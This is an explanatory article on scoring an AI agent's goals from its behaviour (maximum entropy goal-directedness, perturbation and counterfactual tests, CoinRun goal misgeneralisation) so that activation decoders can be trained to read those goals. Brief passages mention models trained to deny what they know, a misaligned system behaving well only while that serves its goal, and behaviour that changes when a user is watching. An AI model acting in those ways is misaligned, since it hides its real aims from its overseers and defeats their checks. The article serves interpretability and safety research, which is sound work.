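# Behavioural goal-directedness scores as labels for activation decoders

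## What does it mean to label a model's goal from its behaviour?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each token, the network runs once from input to output, which is called a forward pass. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. An activation decoder is a second model that takes activations as input and outputs a label or a description in words. The smallest decoders are called probes and output only a label or a value.

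A decoder learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Anyone can label a film review as positive or negative, and a decoder can then learn to predict that label from the activations of a model reading the review. Goals are harder to label, because no record exists of what a model was trying to achieve when it chose an action. One proposal is to score how well each of several possible goals accounts for the model's behaviour, and use the best-scoring goal as the label.

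### An agent in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, in a two-dimensional maze. The model receives the whole maze as text, with one token for each cell. Each turn, it reasons in writing and then moves one square up, down, left or right, until it reaches a goal square (the exit) or runs out of moves. Because of this reasoning, a single move can take many forward passes.

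An agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that it takes action a in situation s. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one episode, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. An observer sees trajectories and has to estimate the policy from them. Arghal and colleagues ran the agent ten times on each maze and counted how often it took each action. They did not use the probabilities the model assigns to the action tokens, because these approach 1 once the model has finished reasoning and so are a poor measure of how variable its choices are.

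The usual way to write down a goal precisely is as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. "Reach the exit" becomes a function worth 1 if the trajectory ends on the exit and 0 otherwise. In one variant of the maze, the researchers included a key but no door for it to open. "Collect the key" is then a rival utility function, worth 1 if the agent picks up the key. Some of the agent's behaviour fits this rival function. The agent picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of trajectories, and 75 per cent of the moves that were not optimal for reaching the exit went towards the key.

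### From behaviour to a trained decoder

The proposal runs in seven steps.

1. Choose the candidate goals and write each as a utility function. In the maze these might be the exit and the key. A probe with two possible outputs will never output a third goal, so whatever is missing from the list at this stage stays missing.
2. Let the agent act in many situations, and save both the trajectories and the activations.
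3. Score each candidate against the behaviour. A crude score is the share of moves that are optimal for the candidate. A more careful one is maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better than chance one can predict the policy by assuming that it optimises the candidate with some degree of competence.
4. Turn the scores into a label. Suppose that the exit accounts for 97 moves in 100 and the key for 60. The simple rule outputs "exit". A cautious rule gives no label when the two scores lie close together, and another option is to keep both scores and train the decoder to predict them.
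5. Attach the label to the saved activations. Someone has to decide here which layers and which tokens to use. Arghal and colleagues found that activations from before the reasoning preserve a broader picture of the maze and longer plans, while those from after it are more sharply about the next move.
6. Train the decoder on the resulting pairs of activations and labels.
7. Test it on cases that it has not met, such as new mazes or a different model.

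The decoder in step 6 could be a language model instead of a probe. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models ("oracles") to answer written questions about another model's activations. They inserted the activations at placeholder tokens in a prompt, next to a question such as whether a text is positive, and trained the oracle on about a million examples to produce the correct answer. A behavioural label would fit this format easily, as the answer to "Which goal is the agent pursuing?"

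### Whether a system has a goal, and which one

"Goal-directedness score" can refer to two different measures, and only one is very useful for training a decoder of intent.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which introduced MEG, distinguishes it from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour the reward function a system is optimising. MEG measures the extent to which the system can be seen as optimising a goal at all. The paper gives the example of a content recommender that someone suspects of trying to change its users' preferences, without a clear idea of the direction. One can compute MEG over a class of utility functions and report the highest score. A high score would support the suspicion, but a decoder trained on that score alone would learn only to output "strongly goal-directed", without identifying the direction in which the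 recommender was steering its users.

At least one study of activations has asked whether a model is goal-directed. Xu and Rivera (2024) trained classifiers to distinguish the activations of models trained with sparse objectives from those of models trained with dense ones, assuming that sparsity correlates with goal-directedness. Such a classifier provides no information about what the goal is.

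To identify the agent's goal, one computes the score for each candidate goal and compares the results. Arghal and colleagues found that the agent's accuracy fell as the mazes grew larger and more crowded with walls, so a low score for the exit may mean only that the maze was hard. The exit may still score higher than the key when difficulty lowers both scores, but this ranking may not hold if the agent is much worse at one task than at the other.

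The comparison cannot settle how finely to describe the goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese wants this cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. The same behaviour fits all of these goals, and only those on the list of candidates can become the label. This hardly matters for a decoder meant to distinguish an agent seeking an exit from one seeking a key, but it matters a good deal for a decoder meant to distinguish "complete the user's task" from "complete the user's task while the user is watching".

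### Other places to get the label

Researchers can label a model's goal from its behaviour or from one of three other sources: the goal stated in the prompt, a goal deliberately trained into the model, or the model's own report of its goal.

The easiest goal label to obtain is the goal stated in the prompt. For *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) wrote 253 programming tasks, each listing two to four sub-tasks for the model to carry out in order. They filled in the program up to the point where the next sub-task was due, so they knew which sub-goal the model should be pursuing at that exact token. Behavioural scores are rarely this precise. However, a model may not pursue the goal it is given. The maze agent was told to reach the exit, so a label taken from the prompt would be "exit" even for the moves that took it off course towards the key.

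Researchers can also train a goal into a model. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on twenty models that other researchers had trained to play Taboo, each hinting at its own secret word without saying it. The experimenter knows the word, and a decoder cannot get it from the prompt because it does not appear there. But training on one narrow task may leave traces in the activations that are unusually easy to read, so success on these models would be a poor guide to models that picked up a goal in some other way. For this reason, 90 per cent of the Taboo models' training data was ordinary chat. The oracle found the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier technique that used the model's internals, so the traces in these models were not especially easy to read.

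Another way to label a model's goal is to ask the model, since words can convey a more specific goal than behaviour can reveal. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the example of ordering a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, a desire nobody could work out by watching the diner. It also notes that language pushes people into more precision than they mean, as when a waiter answers a request for baked beans by asking how many. The bigger weakness for a language model is that its report can be false. Some of the other test models that Karvonen and colleagues used adapted their answers to the user's gender and had also learned in training to deny knowing it.

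Researchers can take labels from prompts or deliberate training only when somebody chose the goal in advance. The goals that worry safety researchers most are ones that nobody chose, and labels for those have to come from what the model says about itself or from how it behaves. The main argument for behavioural labels is that they don't require the model to be honest about itself. However, they are reliable only if the model's behaviour reveals its goal. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with a misaligned goal could behave well for as long as doing so served that goal, and the behavioural label would then be wrong.

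### A pattern in behaviour, or a cause inside

Labelling a model's goal from its behaviour relies on a theory of what it is to have a goal, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. The stance is a method of prediction in which we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those wants. If this works reliably across a wide range of behaviour, then on Dennett's account the system has beliefs and desires, and there is nothing more to having them. Dennett (1988), in *Precis of the intentional stance*, counts any such system as an intentional system "whatever its innards". MacDermott and colleagues present MEG as a formal version of this idea.

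One objection is that the test is too easy to pass, since a lectern behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is. Dennett replies that the stance adds no predictive power here, because we already knew the lectern would not move. MEG has a similar safeguard, in that a system scores zero for any utility function that its actions cannot affect.

The rival view is that a goal is something inside the agent that makes it act. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) argues that we cannot understand acting for a reason without the notion of a cause. His 1963 essay attacked the view, then held by many philosophers, that reasons explain actions without causing them. The main argument for that view was that causal claims rest on induction and laws, whereas people usually know why somebody acted without appealing to either. Davidson agreed that explanations by reasons do not need laws,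 but held that they can, and often must, invoke causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, this kind of causal theory became standard, and most of its defenders add that it is appropriate to ascribe a mental state only to an agent that has the right internal states with the right content.

The two views can lead to different conclusions in the maze. Suppose an agent always moves right if it can, and the exit is always on the right in the mazes we test. "It wants to reach the exit" predicts its moves very well, so the agent passes Dennett's test in those mazes. But it could make the same moves without any internal representation of the exit as a target.

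A decoder receives only activations, so it can recover the goal only if something in the activations varies with the goal. For the decoder's output to count as a reading of intent, that something must also help to produce the action, which is close to Davidson's picture. The proposal is awkward because its labels come from a method designed to work regardless of a system's internals. Dennett thinks it is beyond serious doubt that behaviour shows a real pattern, which one can describe in terms of beliefs and desires. He treats the claim that a matching pattern inside the brain produces it as a separate empirical claim, which one can doubt without doubting the pattern in behaviour.

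Rajcic and Søgaard argue against reading goals from internals in general. Different systems can implement the same goal in different ways, and so can a single system at different times. An agent also need not represent its goal the way an observer would describe it. A mouse that reliably finds cheese may be searching only for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weaker evidence against activation decoders than it may look, because the classifier used the weights of many separate networks, while a decoder typically uses the activations of one model or of close variants of it.

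A thermostat's behaviour is compatible with almost any inner workings, but Dennett argues that as a system becomes more versatile, fewer internal organisations could produce what it does. He expects some version of the claim about matching inner patterns to prove correct for people. For language models, Sen Sharma and colleagues found direct evidence in their programming tasks. They could read the next sub-goal from the output of a small set of the network's components before the model began to carry it out. When they copied that output into a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same sub-goal there. The prompt contained those sub-goals, so the experimenters knew what to look for. When a goal is only inferred from behaviour, its inner counterpart is a guess, and a decoder's failure to learn the labels does not show whether the labels were wrong or the model had no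 such goal inside it.

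## How does maximum entropy goal-directedness score a candidate goal?

To calculate maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), MacDermott and colleagues start with a candidate utility function and work out how an agent would behave if it pursued that function at each possible level of competence. They then keep the level whose predicted behaviour best fits the observed policy.

The paper's running example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees which side the cheese is on and moves one way, receiving utility +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. A model of a perfect cheese-seeker would give probability zero to the other 20 per cent of its moves, so a single mistake would rule the goal out. We therefore need a model of a mouse that wants the cheese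 but is only fairly good at getting it.

### Modelling an imperfect agent

The expected utility of a policy is the utility it obtains on average. The attainable expected utilities are all the averages that some policy could obtain:

att(U) = {u : some policy π has E_π[U] = u}

The mouse's expected utility ranges from −1, if it always walks away from the cheese, to 1, if it always walks towards it. The mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

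Many policies can get the same average utility. A mouse that always finds the cheese on the right, but finds it on the left only 60 per cent of the time, also gets 0.6. For each attainable value, MacDermott and colleagues choose the policy with the highest entropy, the one whose actions are least predictable. For 0.6, that policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time on both sides, because the utility function gives no reason to expect a difference between left and right.

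There is also an argument from games for this choice, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention. If an adversary can pick the true distribution from all those that fit what we know, predicting with the highest-entropy one keeps our expected loss as small as possible. The relevant quantity is causal entropy:

H(π) = −E_π[Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

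The entropy term counts only how unpredictable each action is, given what the agent knew when it acted. If it also counted randomness in the environment, the model would give more probability to actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

For a single decision, we can find the highest-entropy policy with ordinary constrained optimisation. We maximise −Σ π(a) log π(a), subject to the expected utility being u and the probabilities adding up to 1. With a multiplier β for the utility constraint and μ for the other, setting the derivative to zero gives

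−log π(a) − 1 + βU(a) + μ = 0

and therefore

πᵦ(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ_b exp(βU(b))

This is known as a Boltzmann policy, and β is its rationality parameter. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random. As β grows, the agent picks the better action more reliably, and when β is negative, it favours the worse one. Each attainable expected utility has its own value of β, so varying β covers every level of competence.

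### The score

Let Π_U be the set of these highest-entropy policies, one for each attainable expected utility, and let |Aₜ| be the number of actions available at step t. The definition of MEG is

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π[Σₜ (log π′(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/|Aₜ|))]

The first logarithm is the log of the probability the model assigned to the action the agent took. It is zero if that probability was 1 and negative otherwise. The second is the log of the probability that action would get from a uniform guess over the available actions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

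For the mouse, the model's probability of going to the cheese is exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)), which equals 0.8 when β = log 2. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing evenly gives log ½ = −0.69, so MEG is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went to the cheese would fit β = ∞ and score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

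### Decisions in sequence

In a maze, a move matters mostly for the moves it makes possible later. MacDermott and colleagues therefore calculate the value of each action backwards from the last step, n, using a soft Q-function:

Qₙ(a, s) = E[Uₙ | a, s]

Qₜ(a, s) = E[Uₜ + (1/β) log Σ_b exp(βQₜ₊₁(b, sₜ₊₁)) | a, s]

The log-sum-exp term is a softened maximum. When β is large, it is close to the value of the best next action, as it would be for an agent that plans perfectly. The model policy then has the same form as before, with Q in place of U:

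πᵦ(a | s) = exp(βQₜ(a, s)) / Σ_b exp(βQₜ(b, s))

In a Markov decision process (an environment in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state), this is provably the only policy with the highest entropy for each attainable expected utility.

That leaves one number to find. The gradient of the predictive accuracy with respect to β is simply

E_π[U] − E_πᵦ[U]

the average utility that the observed agent obtains minus the average that the model obtains. If the agent does better than the model, β should go up. The algorithm starts from some β, computes the soft Q-function and its policy, compares the two averages, adjusts β and repeats.

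For the mouse, gradient ascent starts at β = 0 and adds the whole gradient at each step. The mouse obtains 0.6 and a random model obtains 0, so β becomes 0.6. The model now obtains about 0.54, so β rises to 0.66, then to 0.68, and continues towards log 2. Accuracy is a concave function of β, so the ascent can't get stuck at a lower local maximum. For a perfectly optimal agent, β grows without bound, but the score still converges.

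Fitting β also keeps the score from depending on the scale of the utility function. An older method, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a weighted sum of chosen features that explains the behaviour. Putting a known utility function straight into its formula would make the result depend on scale. A mouse that always takes the cheese would get an average log-probability of −0.13 with utilities of ±1 and −0.018 with utilities of ±2, although both describe the same preference. In MEG, doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged.

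### Comparing two goals

Suppose an agent faces 100 equally likely situations, each with two possible actions, and every candidate goal gives +1 to one action and −1 to the other. Goals A and B give +1 to the same action in 90 situations and to different actions in the other 10. The agent always takes the action to which A gives +1.

The score for A is log 2 = 0.69 nats per choice. For B, the best model is an agent that pursues B and chooses correctly nine times in ten, so the score is 0.69 + 0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.37. The same calculation works for any other level of agreement between the choices and the goal.

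| Choices out of 100 on which the agent does what the goal recommends | Best β | MEG (nats per choice) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 99 | 2.30 | 0.64 |
| 90 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.47 | 0.49 |
| 0 | −∞ | 0.69 |

B has no influence on the agent, but it scores more than half as much as A because the two goals agree so often. If they agreed in all 100 situations, both would score 0.69.

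These figures assume that the stakes are equal in every situation. If the actions are equally good under B in the 10 situations where it differs from A, the model predicts 90 choices perfectly and gives even odds on the other 10, so B scores 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.62. If almost all of B's stakes are in those 10 situations, the score falls to about 0.07 and the best β is negative. Whoever writes down the candidate goals therefore has to decide how much each outcome matters as well as which is better.

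### Turning scores into labels

The simple rule, which takes the highest score, gives the label A. The cautious rule requires a lead of at least 0.1 nats per choice. It would also give the label A when the goals agree on 90 of the 100 choices, where A leads by 0.33, but it would give no label when they agree on 99, where A leads by 0.06. If the goals agree on all 100, their scores tie and any label would be arbitrary.

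At 90 per cent agreement, A's lead means that the best model of A makes ten typical choices, including one on which the goals differ, about 26 times as probable as the best model of B does. Ten choices could easily include none on which the goals differ, and they would then favour A much less.

Both rules need the sign of β. Multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, including −1, leaves MEG unchanged, so a goal and its exact opposite always score the same. In the table, an agent that acts against a goal on 95 choices out of 100 scores 0.49 for it, which is more than B's 0.37. If those were the only two candidates, the goal that the agent nearly always acts against would score higher. That is reasonable when testing whether the agent's results could be an accident, but that goal would be badly wrong as a label. MacDermott and colleagues note that one can multiply the score by the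 sign of the agent's expected utility minus that of a random policy. The best β has the same sign, because the algorithm moves in that direction from β = 0.

Scores also grow with the number of decisions. The upper limit is the sum of log |Aₜ| over all steps, so with four possible moves, an episode of 10 steps can score up to 13.9 nats and one of 40 steps up to 55.5. Dividing by this limit puts every episode on a scale from 0 to 1. Without this step, a fixed minimum lead would be stricter for short episodes than for long ones, and a decoder trained to predict the scores themselves would partly learn episode length. The division does not change which goal ranks first within one set of episodes.

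Even a perfect agent can't score highly on some goals. An agent reaches the upper limit only if every step has a single best action. In open parts of a maze, going right and then down is often as good as going down and then right. If two of the four moves are always equally good, the model splits its prediction between them, and a perfect agent scores at most log 4 − log 2 = 0.69 per step, half the limit.

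In the extreme case, a goal that the agent's actions cannot affect always scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard object to this safeguard with the example of a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. The mouse scores zero for cheese however it moves, but zero is also the highest possible score there, so one could equally say that the mouse is as cheese-directed as it can be. Labelling should therefore treat such a zero as missing evidence and leave a hungry mouse in that grid unlabelled, rather than label it "does not want cheese".

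*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for ability separately. It first estimates an agent's capabilities in controlled environments, then computes the best behaviour those capabilities allow, to see how willing the agent is to use them. This would help when one candidate goal is much harder to achieve than another.

It also helps to check the fit on choices left out of the calculation. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for agents trained to navigate to objects of a given colour and shape. The study scores each object so that the difference between two scores determines, by the Boltzmann rule, how often the agent should choose one object over the other. It then measures how often these scores predict the more frequent choice for pairs left out of the fit. If they predicted no better than chance, the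 agent would have no stable preferences to turn into a label.

### When the utility function is unknown

MEG can also search for a goal, by taking the highest score over a whole class of utility functions:

MEG_Θ(π) = max over U in Θ of MEG_U(π)

The class might be every function that a given neural network can represent. The algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters together with β. As before, the gradient is a difference of two averages. For each parameter, the algorithm averages the rate at which utility changes with that parameter, once over the agent's behaviour and once over the model's. The search can miss the best function in the class, so the result is only a lower bound.

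One can also choose some variables and allow every utility function over them. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are three functions, up to rescaling. The mouse can prefer cheese, prefer no cheese, or not care.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that a high score shows that behaviour comes close to maximising some function, but not that any particular function is the agent's own. Gleave and Toyer note that many reward functions usually fit the same demonstrations, which is also a problem for inverse reinforcement learning. Even the best function in the class is a set of network parameters, so someone would have to interpret it before using it as a label.

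The search is still useful for checking whether the list of candidate goals is missing one. If the exit and the key both score poorly but a flexible class of functions scores highly, the agent may be pursuing a goal that isn't on the list.

### Final and instrumental goals

An agent that wants one thing will often pursue another as a means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about this. Suppose that an agent's decisions D affect some outcome T only through intermediate variables S. (More precisely, D and T are independent once we know S.) Then

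MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D)

where each score is the highest for any utility function over those variables. The agent looks at least as directed towards the means as towards the end.

Suppose an agent works from Monday to Thursday, and its savings determine whether it can buy a train ticket on Friday. To prove the theorem for this case, we can convert any utility function over having the ticket into one over savings, by giving each amount of savings the average utility it leads to on Friday. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so they produce the same model policies and the same score. The best utility function over savings therefore scores at least as well as any function over having the ticket.

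Because an instrumental goal can score as high as the final goal it serves, an evaluator can detect that an agent has goals without waiting for the final outcome. As MacDermott and colleagues put it, an agent directed towards next week must also be directed towards tomorrow. For labelling, however, this is a serious limitation. "Wants the ticket" and "wants enough money for the ticket" get the same score, and no amount of extra data from the same environment will separate them. Their scores differ only if the link between money and ticket changes, for instance if tickets become free.

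The theorem does not guarantee that every means to an end scores highly. "Wants as much money as possible" would score poorly if the agent stopped working once it could afford the ticket. The theorem also does not apply when the decisions can affect the outcome in another way. If a friend might give the agent a ticket in return for help, the agent could want money on some days and not on others, and its behaviour need not look directed towards money.

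### Results in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of the score in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30 per cent chance of pushing the agent one extra square up. The agent gets a reward of +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. For the unknown-utility score, they used a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units to assign a utility to each square.

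Their first experiment used agents that take the best action most of the time but, with probability ε, move at random. Both the score for the true reward and the unknown-utility score fell towards zero as the policy became more random. At ε = 0.1 the score for the true reward was 2.4 nats, at 0.5 it was 0.20, and from 0.7 upwards it was below 0.01. The unknown-utility score fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then to about 0.1.

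Making one move in ten random (ε = 0.1) removed more than nine-tenths of the score, which was 37.8 for an optimal policy with the same one-square goal. This is probably because MEG's Boltzmann rule makes mistakes rarer when they lose more utility, while these agents slip just as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. A β high enough to fit their good moves therefore gives their slips near the cliff almost zero probability. The neural network could fit the agents better because it could change how much utility each mistake loses.

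Language models may make mistakes of this kind too. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines the Boltzmann rule with a separate probability of a lapse, which does not depend on the actions' values. MEG has no such term, so an agent that has a clear goal but occasionally makes careless moves can get a low score for that goal.

The second experiment varied how easy the goal was by enlarging the goal region to up to four squares along the top row and back column. The researchers scored an optimal policy for each version.

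| Length of goal region (squares) | Score for the true reward | Unknown-utility score (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward fell as the goal region grew, apart from a small rise at the end. MacDermott and colleagues explain that when many policies do well at a task, doing well at it is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The unknown-utility score stayed high because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest part of the region. It therefore did just as well on a narrower goal made up of only those squares, and few other policies do. (For a single square, the unknown-utility score is lower than the one for the true reward, which is possible only because the search gives a lower bound.)

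This could easily produce a wrong label. Suppose the candidates included both "reach any of the four squares" and "reach the nearest ones". The narrower goal would get the higher score, even though the policy is, by design, optimal for the whole region. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this cheese or any cheese. MEG gives an answer, but it scores the narrower description higher whenever the agent has a habit that fits it.

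### What the score depends on

MacDermott and colleagues point out that calculating MEG requires running other policies in the same environment, as well as recording the agent's behaviour, because the algorithm compares the agent with models that act differently. This is easy in a simulated maze, but for an assistant that talks to real people, it would mean finding out how those people would have responded to different answers. MacDermott and colleagues also expect that the calculation may be intractable in environments with many variables. The published experiments ran on a laptop, in a grid of 40 squares.

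The method also treats everything outside the agent as a fixed environment with some randomness. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of two mice racing for one piece of cheese. If one moves away, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the other's best move depends on which is true. Working this out takes game theory, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

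The choice of variables matters even more for language models. If the utility function can depend on the agent's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some function always rewards exactly what the agent did. A language model's actions are the text it writes. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a model on its own output would not be very informative, since a model that always gave the same rambling answer would score as highly as one that was working towards something. The utility function has to concern the effects of the actions, such as the square that the maze agent ends up in or the state of a user's files. If the chosen variables leave out something the agent cares about, its score can be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues also hope to apply MEG to utility functions over a network's hidden states, and *The belief-action gap in language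 model agents* (2026) has fitted a related one-step model to features taken from activations.

MEG describes behaviour only in the situations the agent meets. Two agents in a maze could therefore have very different scores even if their policies differ only in the first move. One might turn left into a long corridor, where it has nothing to decide, while the other turns right into an area full of junctions and takes the best turning at each. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that it might be better to change the agent's situation deliberately and see which goal still predicts its behaviour, because a goal that only happens to correlate with the true one should then predict it less well.

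## What do perturbations and counterfactual environments reveal about which goal is pursued?

An experimenter can change an agent's situation to find out which goal it is pursuing. A robustness test changes something irrelevant to the candidate goal, such as the colour of a maze's walls, and we expect the agent to keep pursuing the goal. A counterfactual test changes something the goal depends on, such as the position of the exit, and we expect the agent's behaviour to change accordingly.

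### Scoring matched pairs

Both tests use matched pairs, which are two environments that are identical except for one deliberate change. Robustness to perturbation is the share of pairs in which pursuit of the goal survives an irrelevant change:

robustness = (pairs in which the agent pursues the goal before and after the change) / (pairs in which it pursues the goal before the change)

For counterfactual consistency, the goal has to recommend different behaviour in the two environments:

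counterfactual consistency = (pairs in which the agent does what the goal recommends in both environments) / (all pairs)

A score p from n pairs has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/n), so a score of 0.9 from 100 pairs has a standard error of 0.03. This formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Ten runs in each of five mazes may not count as 50 independent observations, because a maze that causes the agent to fail once may cause it to fail in all ten runs. The formula also gives a standard error of zero when the agent passes every time. In that case, a common rule of thumb is that the true failure rate could be as high as 3/n, which is 6 per cent after 50 passes.

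Authors use "perturbation" and "counterfactual" differently. *Vision* (2026) calls the smallest edit that leaves a task's meaning unchanged a "counterfactual", although by the definitions above it is a robustness perturbation. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) train a network to infer the beliefs and desires of simulated pedestrians from their routes. In their counterfactual experiments, they edit the inferred beliefs and desires and measure how the network's predictions change. This tests a model of the agent, whereas a behavioural label requires changing the agent's own environment and recording what the agent does.

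### Why a habit can pass the robustness test

Persistence is part of what people usually mean by having a goal. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, for example, describes systems that robustly encode preferred states and pursue them across contexts. But a fixed habit also persists across contexts, as when an agent that always moves right reaches an exit on the right whatever colour the walls are.

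A tougher robustness test disturbs the agent's actions, for instance by pushing it one square off its path. An agent that has memorised a sequence of moves will then get lost, but one that always moves right may still reach the exit. We have to move the exit to rule out that habit.

The table shows what we would expect from four agents if the candidate goal were "get the coin" and the coin normally lay on the right.

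| Agent | Robustness when the background changes | Consistency when the coin moves |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks the coin | High | High |
| Always moves right | High | Low |
| Seeks the coin, but recognises it only against a familiar background | Low | High |
| Moves at random | Low | Low |

### Fifty levels with the coin moved

Suppose an agent learns to play a game in which it starts at the left-hand end of each level and a coin always lies at the right-hand end. Getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end require the same moves, so no amount of data from these levels can show which goal the agent is pursuing. Now suppose we copy 50 levels in which the agent reaches the coin, and move the coin elsewhere in each copy. The agent goes to the coin in 10 of the copies and to the right-hand end in the other 40.

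For "get the coin", this is a counterfactual test, and the score is 10/50 = 0.2. For "reach the right-hand end", the coin's position is irrelevant, so the same 50 pairs are a robustness test, and the score is 40/50 = 0.8. Whether a change is a perturbation or a counterfactual therefore depends on the candidate goal. Both scores have a standard error of 0.057, which gives a range of roughly 0.09 to 0.31 for the coin and 0.69 to 0.91 for the right-hand end.

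"Right-hand end" is clearly the better label, but its score of 0.8 comes from a robustness test, and an agent that just moves right could score the same. A counterfactual test of this goal would have to move the end, for instance by reflecting the level and starting the agent on the right.

The scores add up to 1 only because the agent always went to one place or the other. If it had died on the way in 20 of the copies, those failures would have lowered the scores without showing which goal it was pursuing. The 10 levels in which it got the coin are also ambiguous, because the coin may just have been in its path.

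### CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Training lasted 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. It still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

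Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent in a new environment keeps its abilities but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. To distinguish this from a failure of ability, they compare how well a goal-seeking agent and a simple rule linking observations to actions explain the trajectory. They tested the method on simulated paths in a 20 by 20 grid. It assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-seeking to a policy that walked to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, and 0.07 to one that had memorised a route and wandered at random elsewhere.

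An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often by working out how often a policy would hit an invisible coin. Their agent reached the end without hitting the coin slightly less often than such a policy would, so the coin may have influenced it somewhat.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) showed how much this baseline matters when they repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Their agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels, but a policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. The agent's score is therefore weaker evidence that it was pursuing the coin than it would seem without the baseline.

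One way to correct for accidents is to suppose that the agent seeks the coin, and always gets it, in a share c of levels, and gets it at the baseline rate b in the rest. The observed rate is then p = c + (1 − c)b, which gives

c = (p − b) / (1 − b)

For this agent, c is 0.036/0.445, or about 8 per cent. With 50,000 levels, the gap of 3.6 percentage points is far too large to be sampling error, but it may not show that the agent sought the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent was just better at avoiding monsters and lava. They also saw the agent jump endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. The best baseline is therefore a policy that has the agent's skills but cannot see the coin.

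The paper mainly presents a proprietary training method from the company Aligned AI. An agent trained with it got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels, which makes c about 36 per cent. In the level where the ordinary agent was stuck at the wall, this agent turned back for the coin.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was seeking the wall at the end of the level or just moving right, by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept moving right. "Reach the end wall" would therefore have been the wrong label, although it fits the agent's behaviour in ordinary levels.

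This agent's network has two outputs: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest next to the end wall, which the actor then ran through. A visible coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. Both outputs depend on shared layers, so a decoder trained on activations from those layers with the label "move right" would be reading a network that also carries information about the value of the wall.

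The same paper separated other pairs of goals. One agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. In the test, it could choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, leaving out mazes where the red line was in the way. In another game, keys opened chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. To separate the goal of collecting keys from the goal of opening chests, the researchers had to change the link between the two, as MacDermott and colleagues' theorem suggests.

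### Would the agent adapt if its actions had different consequences?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a stronger causal test, which counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water very effectively, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

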